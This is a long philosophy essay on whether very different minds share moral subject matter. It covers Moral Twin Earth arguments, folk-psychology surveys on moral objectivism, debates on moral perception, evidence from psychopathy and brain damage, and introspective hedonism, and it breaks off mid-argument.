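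This is a consistent defence of naturalism, but it gives no shared standard to minds with very different natures. The comparison with lions and elephants is also flawed, because lions do not debate ethics with elephants, while the ant-like people could argue with us about whether to sacrifice a child for the good of the colony. When they say the sacrifice is right, they seem to be contradicting us, not just describing what a good member of their species would do. On Freiman's theory, "good" always means good of a kind, so the theory cannot easily explain questions about what both species should do together. He leaves open whether his kind of naturalism fails for reasons unrelated to Moral Twin Earth.

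### Standards based on human responses

Response-dependent theories of goodness face the same difficulty, as Sean Holland argued. If "good" on each planet refers to whatever the people there approve of, the two populations are again talking about different things, though most people would say that they disagree.

Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, replies that such arguments work only against theories that define moral value directly in terms of responses. He proposes to define simpler notions, such as harm and benefit, by people's responses, and then to build an account of morality from those notions. An example makes the proposal more plausible. If people on another planet felt no aversion to losing a limb, perhaps because their limbs grow back within a week, we would say that losing a limb hardly harms them, not that they are mistaken about harm. An apparent disagreement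 about harm can thus turn out to be an unproblematic difference in what harms whom.

Wrongness is harder to treat in this way, so a theory like Gert's has to explain how harms and benefits combine to make an act wrong. The inhabitants of the two planets could agree completely about who would be harmed by pushing the man off the bridge, and by how much, and still disagree about whether pushing him is wrong. If the theory uses human responses again to explain wrongness, Holland's objection applies again. If it uses something else, that must be what gives the inhabitants of both planets a common moral subject.

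### Shared words and shared beliefs

Horgan and Timmons's readers translate the Twin Earthlings' word as "right" because of what its users do with it. On the causal theory, the translation depends instead on what the word tracks. In the opposite kind of case, a word could track the same thing as our moral word but have a different practical role. Imagine aliens who feed on human misery and have a word for whatever makes human lives go well, because they need to know what to destroy. If Boyd is right about the cluster of human goods, and this cluster regulates their word, then on the causal theory they are talking about moral goodness and may know a great deal about it. If practical role decides the matter, theirs is not a moral word, and we would have to look for another one that guides their choices.

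If practical role is enough for a shared moral subject, very different minds can easily share one. Any creatures that reason together about what to do and have a general word for recommending actions could disagree with us about right and wrong. But sharing a subject does not make agreement more likely. By stipulation, the people of Earth and Moral Twin Earth each have such a word, yet they have settled on opposite answers. An expressivist can even say that their shared subject is not a property, and that they disagree as two people do when one favours a plan and the other opposes it, without either having to be wrong about any fact.

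Boyd's theory links reference to belief much more closely. A word refers to goodness only if the people who use it tend to learn about goodness, so two communities whose words both refer to it can be expected to agree more over time, as long as nothing distorts their thinking. But no thought experiment can establish that both communities' words refer to goodness. That depends on what regulates their use of the words, which is an empirical question about their needs, history and methods of inquiry. Philosophers who write about Moral Twin Earth give its people whatever temperament and opinions the argument requires. They can use the story to test whether a theory of meaning fits the way we think about disagreement, but not to find out what real creatures with another temperament would come to believe.

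## How ordinary people judge moral disagreement with distant minds

Horgan and Timmons thought it was obvious that an Earthling and a Twin Earthling disagree about right and wrong. They relied on their own judgment and that of other philosophers, who may have learned from each other what to find obvious. Psychologists and philosophers have since presented similar cases to people with little or no philosophical training. They usually describe two individuals who give opposite answers to a moral question and ask whether at least one must be wrong.

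Researchers call "yes" an objectivist answer. People who answer "no" may be relativists, who think both individuals could be right, or may think there is no truth about the matter. According to Moss (2025), researchers have given the same positions different names and used the same names for different positions, so it is safer to compare the questions they asked than the labels they used.

### Robbery and abortion

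Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and matters of taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then picked five statements the student had a strong view on, said that someone else had taken the opposite view, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was. Students scored 3 for a statement if they called it true or false and thought the other person was mistaken, 2 if they did only one of these, and 1 if they did neither.

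Factual statements, such as that Boston is further north than Los Angeles, scored 2.91 on average. Ethical statements scored 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. In a second experiment, Goodwin and Darley asked 76 students whether there could be a correct answer, instead of having them choose between "true", "false" and "opinion". Ethical statements then scored 2.60 and factual ones 2.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

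The averages hide large differences between moral issues. In the first experiment, 61% of students called it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad, but only 2% called it true that abortion is permissible, and 92% called that statement an opinion. The students' lower certainty about abortion doesn't fully explain the difference. They agreed strongly that it is good to donate anonymously, with an average rating of 5.42 out of 6, yet only 36% called this true. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight ethical statements in the same category.

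In *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, Pölzler (2016) argues that this study and three other early ones show that most people are pluralists, meaning they are realists about some moral issues but not others. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether ordinary people are moral realists without specifying the issue.

### A classmate, a Mamilon and a Pentar

Goodwin and Darley's students were judging people much like themselves. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suggested that this had affected the students' answers, and compared morality with the seasons. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, most people will say that one of them must be wrong. But they will answer differently if one of the speakers is Australian, so their first answer doesn't show that they believe in a single worldwide winter.

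Sarkissian and colleagues asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York about a father who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and a man who tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby. In each case one of the student's classmates thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. The experimenters randomly assigned each student to one of three versions, in which this other individual was:

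- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college
- a Mamilon, a member of an isolated tribe in the Amazon with a traditional warrior culture
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe

The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

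Students' answers varied widely, so these averages do not mean that the typical student was unsure about the Mamilon and mildly relativist about the Pentar. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of answers around the average, was above 2 in every version. It would be exactly 2 if students had chosen all seven points on the scale equally often, so many must have chosen points near the ends. Objectivist answers became less common as the disputants became more different, but a good number of students still thought that either the classmate or the Pentar had to be wrong.

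Sarkissian and colleagues ran five more studies to rule out other explanations. American students might have thought it rude to criticise other cultures, so the second study repeated the first with 151 students in Singapore. The pattern was similar but weaker, with the disputant's identity accounting for about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% in New York. This is some evidence that the effect is not limited to Americans, though both groups were university students taking introductory philosophy courses.

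In the third study, 61 students in South Carolina read all three versions. People often correct an inconsistency when they can see it, but these students' answers still differed between versions, averaging 5.2 for Sam, 4.3 for the Mamilon and 3.7 for the Pentar. They apparently thought the difference was justified.

The fourth study tested whether the students thought only that different acts are right in different places, as different diets are healthy for different animals. Sarkissian and colleagues made the killer and the stabber American for some of the 118 students and Algerian for others. This made little difference, but who was judging the act still mattered a great deal. Realists can easily accept that an act may be right for one agent and wrong for another, but it is much harder for them to accept that two observers can give opposite verdicts on a single act and both be correct.

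The students also did not think that everything is relative. In the fifth study, with 88 students at Duke University, the average rating was 3.3 when a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about the morality of acts such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, and 5.5 when they disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

In the sixth study, Sarkissian and colleagues checked whether students who denied that anyone was "wrong" only meant that both sides had reasonable grounds. They asked some of the 90 students whether at least one belief must be incorrect, and others whether at least one person must lack a good reason. In the moral cases, average agreement was 2.9 for "incorrect" and 4.4 for "no good reason". In the cases about pasta and Napoleon, it was 4.7 and 3.0. The students evidently distinguished truth from justification, and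 in the moral cases they were reluctant to say that one of the beliefs had to be false.

### Disagreement without error

Philosophers have often reasoned, as Hare did about the missionary and the cannibals, that people who genuinely disagree must mean the same thing by their words, because one side denies what the other asserts. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe call two claims exclusionary if at least one of them must be false, and they call the step from moral disagreement to exclusionary claims the exclusion inference. Horgan and Timmons's argument against the causal theory of moral words depends on a step of this kind.

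Khoo and Knobe tested the inference by asking about disagreement and error separately. In their first experiment, 248 people recruited online read that Jim overhears someone say that Dylan, who stabbed a passerby to test his knife, did nothing morally wrong. Jim replies, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Depending on the version, the other speaker was a classmate, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial. Some participants rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No", and others rated whether at least one of the judgments must be incorrect. In the second experiment, with 521 people, they replaced the question about "No" with one that asked directly whether the two speakers disagree. The averages, again out of 7, were as follows.

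| Statement participants rated | Same culture | Other culture | Extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim can appropriately say "No" (first experiment) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| At least one is incorrect (first experiment) | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| The speakers disagree (second experiment) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| At least one is incorrect (second experiment) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

Participants thought that Jim disagreed with the alien almost as much as with the classmate, but they were less inclined to think that either Jim or the alien had to be incorrect. In a third experiment, with 299 people, Jim corrected an alien who said that Napoleon used to go into battle in a helicopter. The averages for "No" (5.6) and "incorrect" (5.2) did not differ significantly. For the stabbing, they were 5.1 and 3.7.

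If two people can disagree without either having to be incorrect, they must be disagreeing about something other than which claim is true. In Khoo and Knobe's example, Cody says, "Let's get a coffee," and Sally says, "No, let's get a beer." They disagree, although neither has said anything true or false. Khoo and Knobe think that people who make assertions also propose how the conversation should go on. Jim and the alien may be making proposals that cannot both be accepted, even if what each says is true by the standards that apply to it.

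Many people seem to think that speakers like the Earthling and the Twin Earthling disagree but that neither has to be wrong, which weakens the case for shared meaning. A defender of the causal theory can accept that the two disagree and deny that this shows they are talking about the same thing. Like Copp's reply, though, this defence leaves each side with its own moral truths. Relativists also predict these judgments, so they aren't evidence for the causal theory in particular.

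Khoo and Knobe's results are less decisive than they first appear. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so nobody said both that the speakers disagreed and that neither had to be incorrect. In the second experiment, the average rating for "incorrect" was 4.2 even for the extraterrestrial, which is slightly above the middle of the scale. Participants may also have had a reason to excuse the extraterrestrial that is unrelated to relativism.

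### Does the alien know that stabbing hurts?

Someone who hears that a Mamilon approves of a stabbing may assume the Mamilon is picturing a ritual with a willing victim. A Pentar might not know that humans dislike being stabbed. In either case, the two judges have different acts in mind, so both could be right even if there is a single moral truth about each act.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, looked for such assumptions. They first repeated the original experiment with 615 American adults and found the same decline, from 5.8 for a fellow American to 4.9 for the Mamilon and 4.3 for the Pentar. They then asked participants whether they had assumed that the other judge understood that the victim did not want to be harmed. Agreement fell from 5.7 for the American to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants who assumed more understanding gave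 more objectivist answers. Even after Sousa and colleagues adjusted for this assumption, the Mamilon and the Pentar received fewer objectivist answers, so it explained only part of the decline.

In the next study, with 244 people, they specified that the murdered child was healthy and that the stabbed person was innocent and unwilling. They also let participants choose among three answers: only the judge who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. When the other judge was an American, 82% chose the first answer, compared with 74% for the Mamilon and 53% for an alien who did not experience friendship, love, pleasure or pain.

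Sousa and colleagues then separated what the alien could feel from what it could understand. They gave 238 people one of three descriptions of an alien who thinks a stabbing is not wrong. When the alien had human feelings and understood that people find being stabbed painful and undesirable, 74% said that only the human judge was correct. When it understood this but lacked human feelings, 70% said so. When it lacked both the feelings and the understanding, 48% did.

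Most participants did not think an alien must feel pain to be mistaken about cruelty, as long as it knows what pain is like for its victims. This is close to the naturalist's claim that the same moral facts hold for all minds. It is less clear why ignorance made such a difference. People do not generally excuse ignorant aliens, since Khoo and Knobe's participants thought either Jim or the alien had to be wrong about Napoleon's helicopter. Sousa and colleagues suggest that an alien who doesn't know that stabbing hurts is in effect judging a harmless act, and may judge that act correctly. Some participants may instead have thought such an alien could not make moral judgments at all. One wrote that a being without these experiences could not tell right from wrong.

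The experiment also has a flaw, because the alien's stated opinion mentioned pain only when the alien understood. In that case, its opinion was that the stabbing was not wrong even though it caused an innocent person undesirable pain. This sounds more callous than the version without the words about pain, which may have made participants readier to reject it.

A further study, with 254 people, asked about acts within Mamilon society. Participants read that a Mamilon father kills his child, as is common practice there, and that an outsider calls this inherently wrong, whatever the cultural norms. When the father killed a healthy child because he found it unattractive, 92% said the outsider was correct. When the child had a deadly, contagious disease and was suffering and unlikely to survive, 37% said so. Sousa and colleagues conclude that people are objectivists about harm when they see it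 as unjust. They acknowledge that they tested only a few acts, on Americans recruited through one website.

Khoo and Knobe used the same stabbing case and did not specify what their extraterrestrials knew about human pain, so the same doubt applies to their study. If participants thought that Jim and the alien were picturing different acts, they could, without being relativists, have said that the two disagreed and that neither had to be incorrect.

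### How far the answers can be trusted

Better-designed surveys have not produced a consensus. Pölzler and Wright (2019) designed the survey in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* to address doubts about whether earlier ones had measured belief in objective moral truth. Most of their participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Their results may differ from those of Sousa and colleagues partly because the two studies asked about different issues. Nearly everyone condemns a father who murders his child for being ugly, but people are much less objectivist about matters such as abortion, judging by Goodwin and Darley's figures.

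People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo compare two ways of measuring objectivism and note that people's judgments vary considerably with the moral claim, the measure and the similarity of the disputants. Even the standard question, whether one of two disputants must be mistaken, can get a yes from someone who isn't a moral realist. An error theorist thinks that nothing is morally wrong, and so can agree that the disputant who condemns the act is mistaken.

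Answers also vary with things that have little bearing on whether moral facts exist. Beebe reports that Goodwin and Darley later found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think most others share it, and treat condemnations as more objective than praise for good deeds. In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), younger participants saw ethical statements as less objective than older participants did.

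Some realists argue that we should presume morality is objective until someone shows otherwise, because ordinary people experience it that way. The surveys weaken this argument, since many people do not experience all of morality as objective. But the surveys do not strongly support the opposite presumption either, because people's answers change easily.

Khoo and Knobe say explicitly that their evidence concerns moral language. They imagine researchers who study the English word "here" by asking whether two people in different places could both be right if one says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second," and the other denies it. The answers could help the researchers understand what "here" means, even if the respondents knew no physics and answered incorrectly. But the survey could not measure the speed of light. Similarly, a survey about Dylan and his knife can show what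 English speakers mean by "wrong", but not whether stabbing people is wrong.

The surveys are limited evidence of how people would interpret the moral language of distant minds. Khoo and Knobe's alien says in English that Dylan did nothing "morally wrong", so participants did not have to decide whether to translate a word from the alien's own language that way. The experimenters also did not tell participants which property regulates the alien's word, whereas Horgan and Timmons do tell their readers. And because the experimenters chose the alien's opinion, the surveys are no better evidence than Moral Twin Earth of what real creatures with no experience of pain would come to believe.

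## Moral perception and what happens when a human faculty is missing

We have no alien minds to study, but some people lack a faculty that most humans use to judge right and wrong, and experimenters can question them. Whether we should expect these people to miss moral facts depends on how other people learn those facts. Some philosophers think people can literally see that an act is wrong, in which case someone without the right faculty may be unable to see that wrongness. Others think people see only ordinary things, such as flames and a struggling animal, and infer that the act is wrong. On this view, anyone who could learn the same ordinary facts and draw the inference would reach the same conclusion.

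### Seeing wrongness

A dog can watch a man slash a stranger's tyres, but presumably it does not see that the act is wrong. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, argues that a human onlooker can see the wrongness by seeing the properties that make the act wrong. The onlooker also needs some background knowledge, such as that the car belongs to someone else.

Audi thinks that injustice, unlike a cube, has no distinctive look. Suppose someone gives medicine to a feverish boy and none to a girl with the same fever. An onlooker sees the unequal treatment and also feels that it is unfitting. This counts as moral perception only if the feeling responds to the features that make the treatment unjust, rather than merely accompanying the seeing. Audi suggests that a child could be disturbed in this way before acquiring the concept of injustice.

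Audi argues that people can see wrongness even if wrongness itself does not act on their eyes. When he recognises a woman called Rosaria at an airport, her colours and shape, rather than the property of being Rosaria, are the main causes of his recognition. The features that ground an injustice can cause someone to see it in the same way. This is a good defence of moral perception, but it does not answer Harman's challenge about the burning cat, because Audi stays neutral on whether moral properties cause anything. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with the features that ground it can go further and say that wrongness itself affects what people see.

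Audi also allows for differences between species. Humans see a tree by seeing its colours and shape, which they see directly. Another species might start from different features, as a bat does with echoes. Such a creature could presumably perceive the same injustice we do if it could detect the unequal treatment and had the sensibility to find it unfitting. Audi thinks the grounds of moral perception are open to everyone, which gives people a basis for ethical agreement but does not guarantee it.

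In *Moral Perception*, Chappell (2008) proposes that moral properties are patterns in the world, and that people with the right upbringing recognise them at a glance, as a literate person reads a word. Sixteen dots in four rows of four, for example, can be seen as four small squares or as a fat cross with a dot in each corner, and both patterns are there whether or not anyone notices them. Someone who knows no Russian can see every letter of the Russian word for "bread" and still not recognise the word.

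Chappell quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that creatures with other senses or interests might perceive patterns that we cannot. They might also miss some that we perceive. But Chappell thinks a mind without the relevant perception can still infer many of the same facts, though more slowly. A colour scientist with enough data could calculate that a surface is green without seeing its colour. Similarly, an alien that could not recognise cruelty at a glance might still work out that an act was cruel.

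Under this model, different minds can easily agree on which patterns exist, because it counts so many patterns as real. If kind acts form a pattern, so do acts that increase the number of equilateral pentagons, the goal of the Pentars in the survey experiments. A human and a Pentar could each confirm that both patterns exist and still disagree about which one is moral. Chappell suggests human interests pick out the moral patterns, including interests people would have whatever kind of creature they were. He does not claim to have shown which patterns these are, and he concedes that relativism has not been refuted.

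### Seeing the facts and inferring the rest

A physicist like the one in Harman's example may think of a proton as soon as she sees a vapour trail. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, points out that this does not show that she visually experiences the proton. She may see only the trail and infer the proton so habitually that she does not notice the inference. He thinks moral experience works the same way. When a person sees someone burning a cat, her background moral beliefs and training lead her to think immediately that the act is wrong. She also feels revulsion, which is so closely tied to this thought that the whole experience seems like a single act of seeing.

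Väyrynen's main argument for this account is that it is simpler. Everyone already accepts that people make quick, unconscious inferences and have emotional reactions, and he thinks these explain the experience without any perception of wrongness.

People also reach moral conclusions about things they have not seen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* describes an example from the philosopher James Hutton, in which someone reads a book about the brutality of slavery and comes to believe that slavery is wrong. Defenders of moral perception can reply that they never claimed all moral beliefs come from the senses. But they then need a second explanation for the reader's belief, and have to show that it would not explain the onlooker's belief equally well.

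David Faraci argues that even genuine moral perception would depend on earlier knowledge. Norm can see from Vera's scowl that she is angry, but he gains knowledge this way only if he already knows that scowls go with anger. Likewise, someone who sees that an act is wrong because it is cruel gains knowledge only if they already know how cruelty and wrongness are connected. If Faraci is right, an alien with human eyesight but without this knowledge could watch the cat burn and learn nothing about wrongness. Väyrynen's account has the same implication for an alien that lacks the background moral beliefs. In both cases, we still need to know where people got this background knowledge or these beliefs.

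### Do moral words reach awareness faster?

Psychologists have tried to test whether moral concerns affect perception itself. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) flashed words on a screen just long enough for people to detect them, and masked each one with an image that interrupts visual processing. Participants had to say whether they had seen a word or a meaningless string of letters. In three experiments, they correctly identified moral words more often than non-moral words matched for length and frequency. According to MindBlog's *Morality and perception speed* (2014), people could identify moral words after 40 milliseconds but needed 50 milliseconds for non-moral words.

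Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, argued that the effect comes from memory. Moral words such as "justice" and "crime" are related to each other, so reading one makes the next easier to recognise, whereas the non-moral words had no common theme. They repeated the experiment with words about fashion, including "pajamas", and with words about transport. Both sets showed the same advantage over unrelated words, which suggests that the advantage does not depend on moral content. In *Cognition does not affect perception*, they make similar criticisms of many other experiments that seem to show beliefs or desires changing what people see.

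The advantage for moral words is probably real. Gantman, Devraj-Kizuk and colleagues (2020) found it again in *The time-course of moral perception*, but replicating the result cannot settle which explanation is right if both predict it. Even if moral concerns sharpen perception, that would mainly be evidence of what people care about. Hungry people are better at detecting food words, but we would not expect the same of a creature that lives on sunlight. The experiments also used words, and someone who recognises the word "cruel" quickly may be no better at recognising cruelty.

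### Werner's contrast argument

Werner (2016), in *Moral perception and the contents of experience*, argues for moral perception by comparing two people who watch the same event. One is a typical adult. The other understands what people and animals feel but has no emotional empathy, so the distress of others does not distress him. Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, calls them Norma and Pathos. In outline, the argument is:

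1. When Norma and Pathos watch the cat burn, their overall experiences differ.
2. The best explanation is that their perceptual experiences differ.
3. If their perceptual experiences differ, they present different properties.
4. The relevant difference is that only Norma's experience presents the act as wrong.
5. So people can perceive at least some moral properties.

Werner considers whether Norma and Pathos might differ only in their judgments or desires. He replies that someone could train Pathos to judge that burning cats is wrong, and even to want it to stop, and Pathos's experience would still be unlike Norma's.

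Reiland objects to step 2. By stipulation, Norma feels empathy and Pathos does not, and the feeling of empathy is enough to make their overall experiences differ. He adds that perceived wrongness would add nothing to the explanation of Norma's belief. She sees the cat burn, feels empathy, has the intuition that the act is wrong and comes to believe it. These steps already explain her belief, whether or not her empathy also changes how the act looks to her.

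Reiland's objection is convincing, but it does not show that empathy is unimportant. Hutton's *Moral Experience* uses the name "emotional intuitionism" for the view that moral experiences consist of emotions. If emotions are also a source of moral knowledge, Pathos lacks this source even though his eyesight is normal. Väyrynen describes a similar person, Alex, who has no emotional response to the cat but can learn and apply moral norms. Alex judges that the act is bad, but he has to figure it out. Neither story is evidence of how people like Pathos and Alex actually judge, but psychologists have studied people who resemble them.

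### Psychopathy

Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, rating people on 20 traits for a total score from 0 to 40. The traits include callousness and lack of remorse, but also impulsiveness and a history of crime, so a high score does not mean that someone has no empathy at all.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British high-security hospitals about stories of misbehaving children. In some stories a child harmed someone, for example by hitting them, and in others a child only broke a convention, for example by talking in class. Even young children usually say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Blair thought people learn this moral/conventional distinction through their distress at the suffering of others, so he predicted that psychopaths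 would not make it.

Blair's prediction was right, but not in the way he expected. He had thought psychopaths would say that hitting was acceptable if a teacher allowed it. Instead, they said that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to convince the staff that they had reformed. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when explaining why acts were wrong.

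Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) designed a test on which this strategy would not help. They gave 109 prison inmates a list of acts and told them how many were wrong even without a rule against them, so an inmate who labeled every act that way would make many mistakes. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the inmates performed, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

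If psychopathy scores and performance had a true correlation of 0.15, a study of 109 people would fail to detect it about two times in three. Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) did find a small effect in a meta-analysis of studies covering several thousand people. Psychopathy was related to unusual moral judgment and reasoning, but the average correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2. At a correlation of 0.15, someone in the more psychopathic half of a group has about a 55% chance of also being in the half with the more unusual judgments, compared with 50% if there were no relation.

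This is much less than we would expect if people needed empathy to recognise wrongness in the way they need sight to see colour, since a blind person cannot sort unlabelled cloths by colour at all. However, we can learn little about the few people with hardly any empathy from a correlation across the whole range of scores, and Blair's sample of ten is too small to make up for this.

Psychopaths may also seem to be counterexamples to motivational internalism, but an internalist can say that they are only reporting what other people call wrong.

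### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries can weaken emotions that people grew up with. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region behind the lower forehead. Patients with such damage typically show little compassion, shame or guilt, although their general intelligence is normal and they know the usual social rules. Koenigs and his colleagues compared the six patients with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 who had no brain damage. All 30 participants read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one described.

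When most people found the answer obvious, the patients gave the same answer. For example, they would not abandon a baby to escape the burden of caring for it. But when the only way to save several lives was to directly harm another person, the patients endorsed doing so roughly twice as often as the comparison groups. In one such scenario, a group of people are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a parent can prevent their discovery only by smothering a crying baby.

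We cannot say whether the patients had lost moral knowledge without deciding which answers are right. A utilitarian might say that emotion misleads most people in the difficult cases and that the injury removed a bias. Someone who believes in strict duties might say that the patients no longer noticed something important. Both could accept that people with similar upbringings and the same facts can reach different moral beliefs because their emotions differ. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, because there were only six patients.

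### Another route or other people's conclusions?

In familiar cases, people with reduced emotion make nearly the same moral judgments as everyone else. The emotion they still have may be part of the explanation. They may also reach the same facts by another route, such as noticing who gets hurt and reasoning about it, or they may have learned the right answers from people whose emotions are normal. Of these explanations, only another route to the facts would give us any reason to expect an alien that lacked empathy and had never met a human to share our moral beliefs.

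People who lack a faculty may still be able to learn at least some of the relevant facts in other ways. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied people who have been unable to feel pain since birth. They recognised pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but they tended to underestimate the pain in films of injuries when they could not see or hear the victim's reaction. They could therefore learn about pain without having felt it, but knowing that someone is in pain is not the same as knowing that the pain is bad.

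Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people reach moral conclusions in a different way. She thought that some of them have trouble understanding what others feel and become conscientious by reasoning about how to treat people. Later research weakens this example by suggesting that many autistic people feel as much concern as anyone else once they know that someone is suffering. They may find out how others feel in a different way but respond with the same emotions.

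People who can't see all the differences between colours can still learn from others how those colours relate. In a 1992 experiment, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people with red-green colour blindness to judge how similar various colours were. When they had only the colours' names, they treated red and green as very different, and their answers were close to those of people with normal vision. When they looked at coloured samples, they found red and green much more alike.

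Most moral tests resemble the version with names. The inmates had heard all their lives that it is wrong to hit people. Aharoni and his colleagues counted the ordinary classification of each act as the correct answer, so an inmate could do well just by knowing what other people think. The patients in the study by Koenigs and colleagues had grown up with normal emotions, so they could have formed their moral beliefs before their injuries. It may be significant that they differed from other people in the difficult cases, where they were less likely to remember an agreed answer.

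Several kinds of observation would help to separate discovery from learning:

- **New cases.** Researchers could describe an unfamiliar practice that looks harmless by the usual rules but in fact hurts people. Someone who had only learned the rules would approve of it, while someone who worked out its effects and understood why they matter would not.
- **Mistakes that a community teaches.** Suppose a society wrongly accepts a cruel practice. If people with little empathy come to reject it as early as others do, and for reasons they have worked out themselves, they are not just repeating what they were taught.
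- **Reasons.** People who have found out for themselves why an act is wrong should be able to say what would make it permissible. The psychopaths in Blair's study mentioned victims' welfare less than the other offenders did, which is weak evidence that they had learned verdicts without the reasons for them.
- **Early loss of emotion.** People who lost normal emotional responses in infancy have had the same opportunity as others to learn from teachers, but cannot be relying on moral beliefs formed before the loss.

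In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable families and had roughly normal intelligence, yet they reasoned about moral dilemmas much as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. People who suffer such damage as adults do not usually reason this way. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found that people with early damage were more willing than others to endorse harming someone for their own benefit.

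Teaching and reasoning apparently did not give these patients ordinary moral beliefs, so emotion seems to help humans form moral beliefs as well as act on them. A child's distress at a friend's tears might reveal that hurting people is bad, or fear of disapproval might only make the child pay more attention to what adults teach. Early brain damage also affects planning and the ability to learn from punishment, so the patients' difficulties may not all come from a lack of feeling. An alien without empathy might have none of these other difficulties, so the patients are not good evidence of what it could learn.

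## Introspection of pleasure and pain

An alien without empathy could still feel its own pleasure and pain. Some philosophers think this would be enough for it to discover the most basic moral facts, because any creature that attends closely to its own pleasure can tell that the pleasure is good. Forming beliefs about what one's own experience is like by attending to it is called phenomenal introspection. If they are right, very different minds could each use it to learn the same moral truth independently.

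In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu gives two arguments for a view of this kind. He concludes that pleasure is the only good thing, a position known as ethical hedonism, and that goodness and pleasure are the same thing. He uses "pleasure" for whatever makes an experience feel better, so the word covers delight at a friend's success as well as the taste of good food. He counts as a naturalist realist because pleasure is a natural feature of some minds and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

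### The Reliability Argument

In outline, the Reliability Argument runs as follows:

1. A process of forming beliefs is reliable to the extent that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Phenomenal introspection is reliable when it produces the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other process that produces moral beliefs is independently reliable.
4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

If a process produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of those 1,000 beliefs should be 95.4% confident in it. Applying this measure to ethics would be circular if we assumed which moral beliefs are true. Sinhababu instead suggests judging each process by its accuracy on non-moral questions, whether it leads people to contradict each other, and whether anything in its history would have made it accurate.

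He thinks introspection is reliable on non-moral questions. People who attend to their experience of looking at a lemon can tell that the experience is bright, and those who attend to the sound of a drum can tell that it is loud. Similarly, he says, people who attend to pleasure can tell that it is good. He compares this to Galileo, who had found his telescope accurate about distant things on Earth and so trusted it when it showed moons around Jupiter. Introspection can't show which actions are right or which traits are virtues, since it only produces beliefs about experience.

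He uses evolutionary debunking arguments and the extent of moral disagreement, for example over genocide, to argue that other processes are unreliable. When people contradict each other about an objective matter, some of them must be wrong, and any process that produces most moral beliefs must have produced many of the errors. Suppose people hold 1,000 moral beliefs, of which 400 are false, and emotion produced 900 of the 1,000. Even if the other 100 are all false, emotion produced at least 300 of the errors, so at most two thirds of its beliefs are true. This reasoning doesn't apply to introspection, because introspection produces only a tiny share of moral beliefs. Testimony and logical inference don't count as independently reliable, because they produce true moral beliefs only when they start from true ones.

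In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu says we should doubt other moral claims rather than reject them. He thinks friendship, for example, may be good in itself, but we have no reliable way of knowing that it is. He then appeals to simplicity to identify goodness with pleasure, just as chemists concluded that water is H2O without testing every lake.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette holds a related view she calls analytic hedonism. In *Precis of The Feeling of Value*, she argues that people observe basic moral facts all the time, because they are directly acquainted with the goodness and badness of some of their own experiences. She thinks the concept of goodness comes from these experiences. A child can acquire the concept of good from enjoying a warm bath, just as she can acquire the concept of yellow from seeing a lemon. On this account, anyone who says that a pleasure is not good to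 any degree contradicts herself, so Rawlette has to reject Moore's claim that it is an open question whether pleasure is good.

### Does a good record carry over?

Astronomers could check Galileo's telescope against better ones, but nobody has a better instrument for checking whether introspection is right about the goodness of pleasure. The telescope's accuracy with ships and towers was a reason to trust it about the sky, but did not guarantee that it would be accurate about everything there. Through it, Galileo saw Saturn as three separate bodies in a row. Nearly fifty years later, Christiaan Huygens worked out that the planet has a ring. Astronomers found the mistake because they built better telescopes and could predict what each would show.

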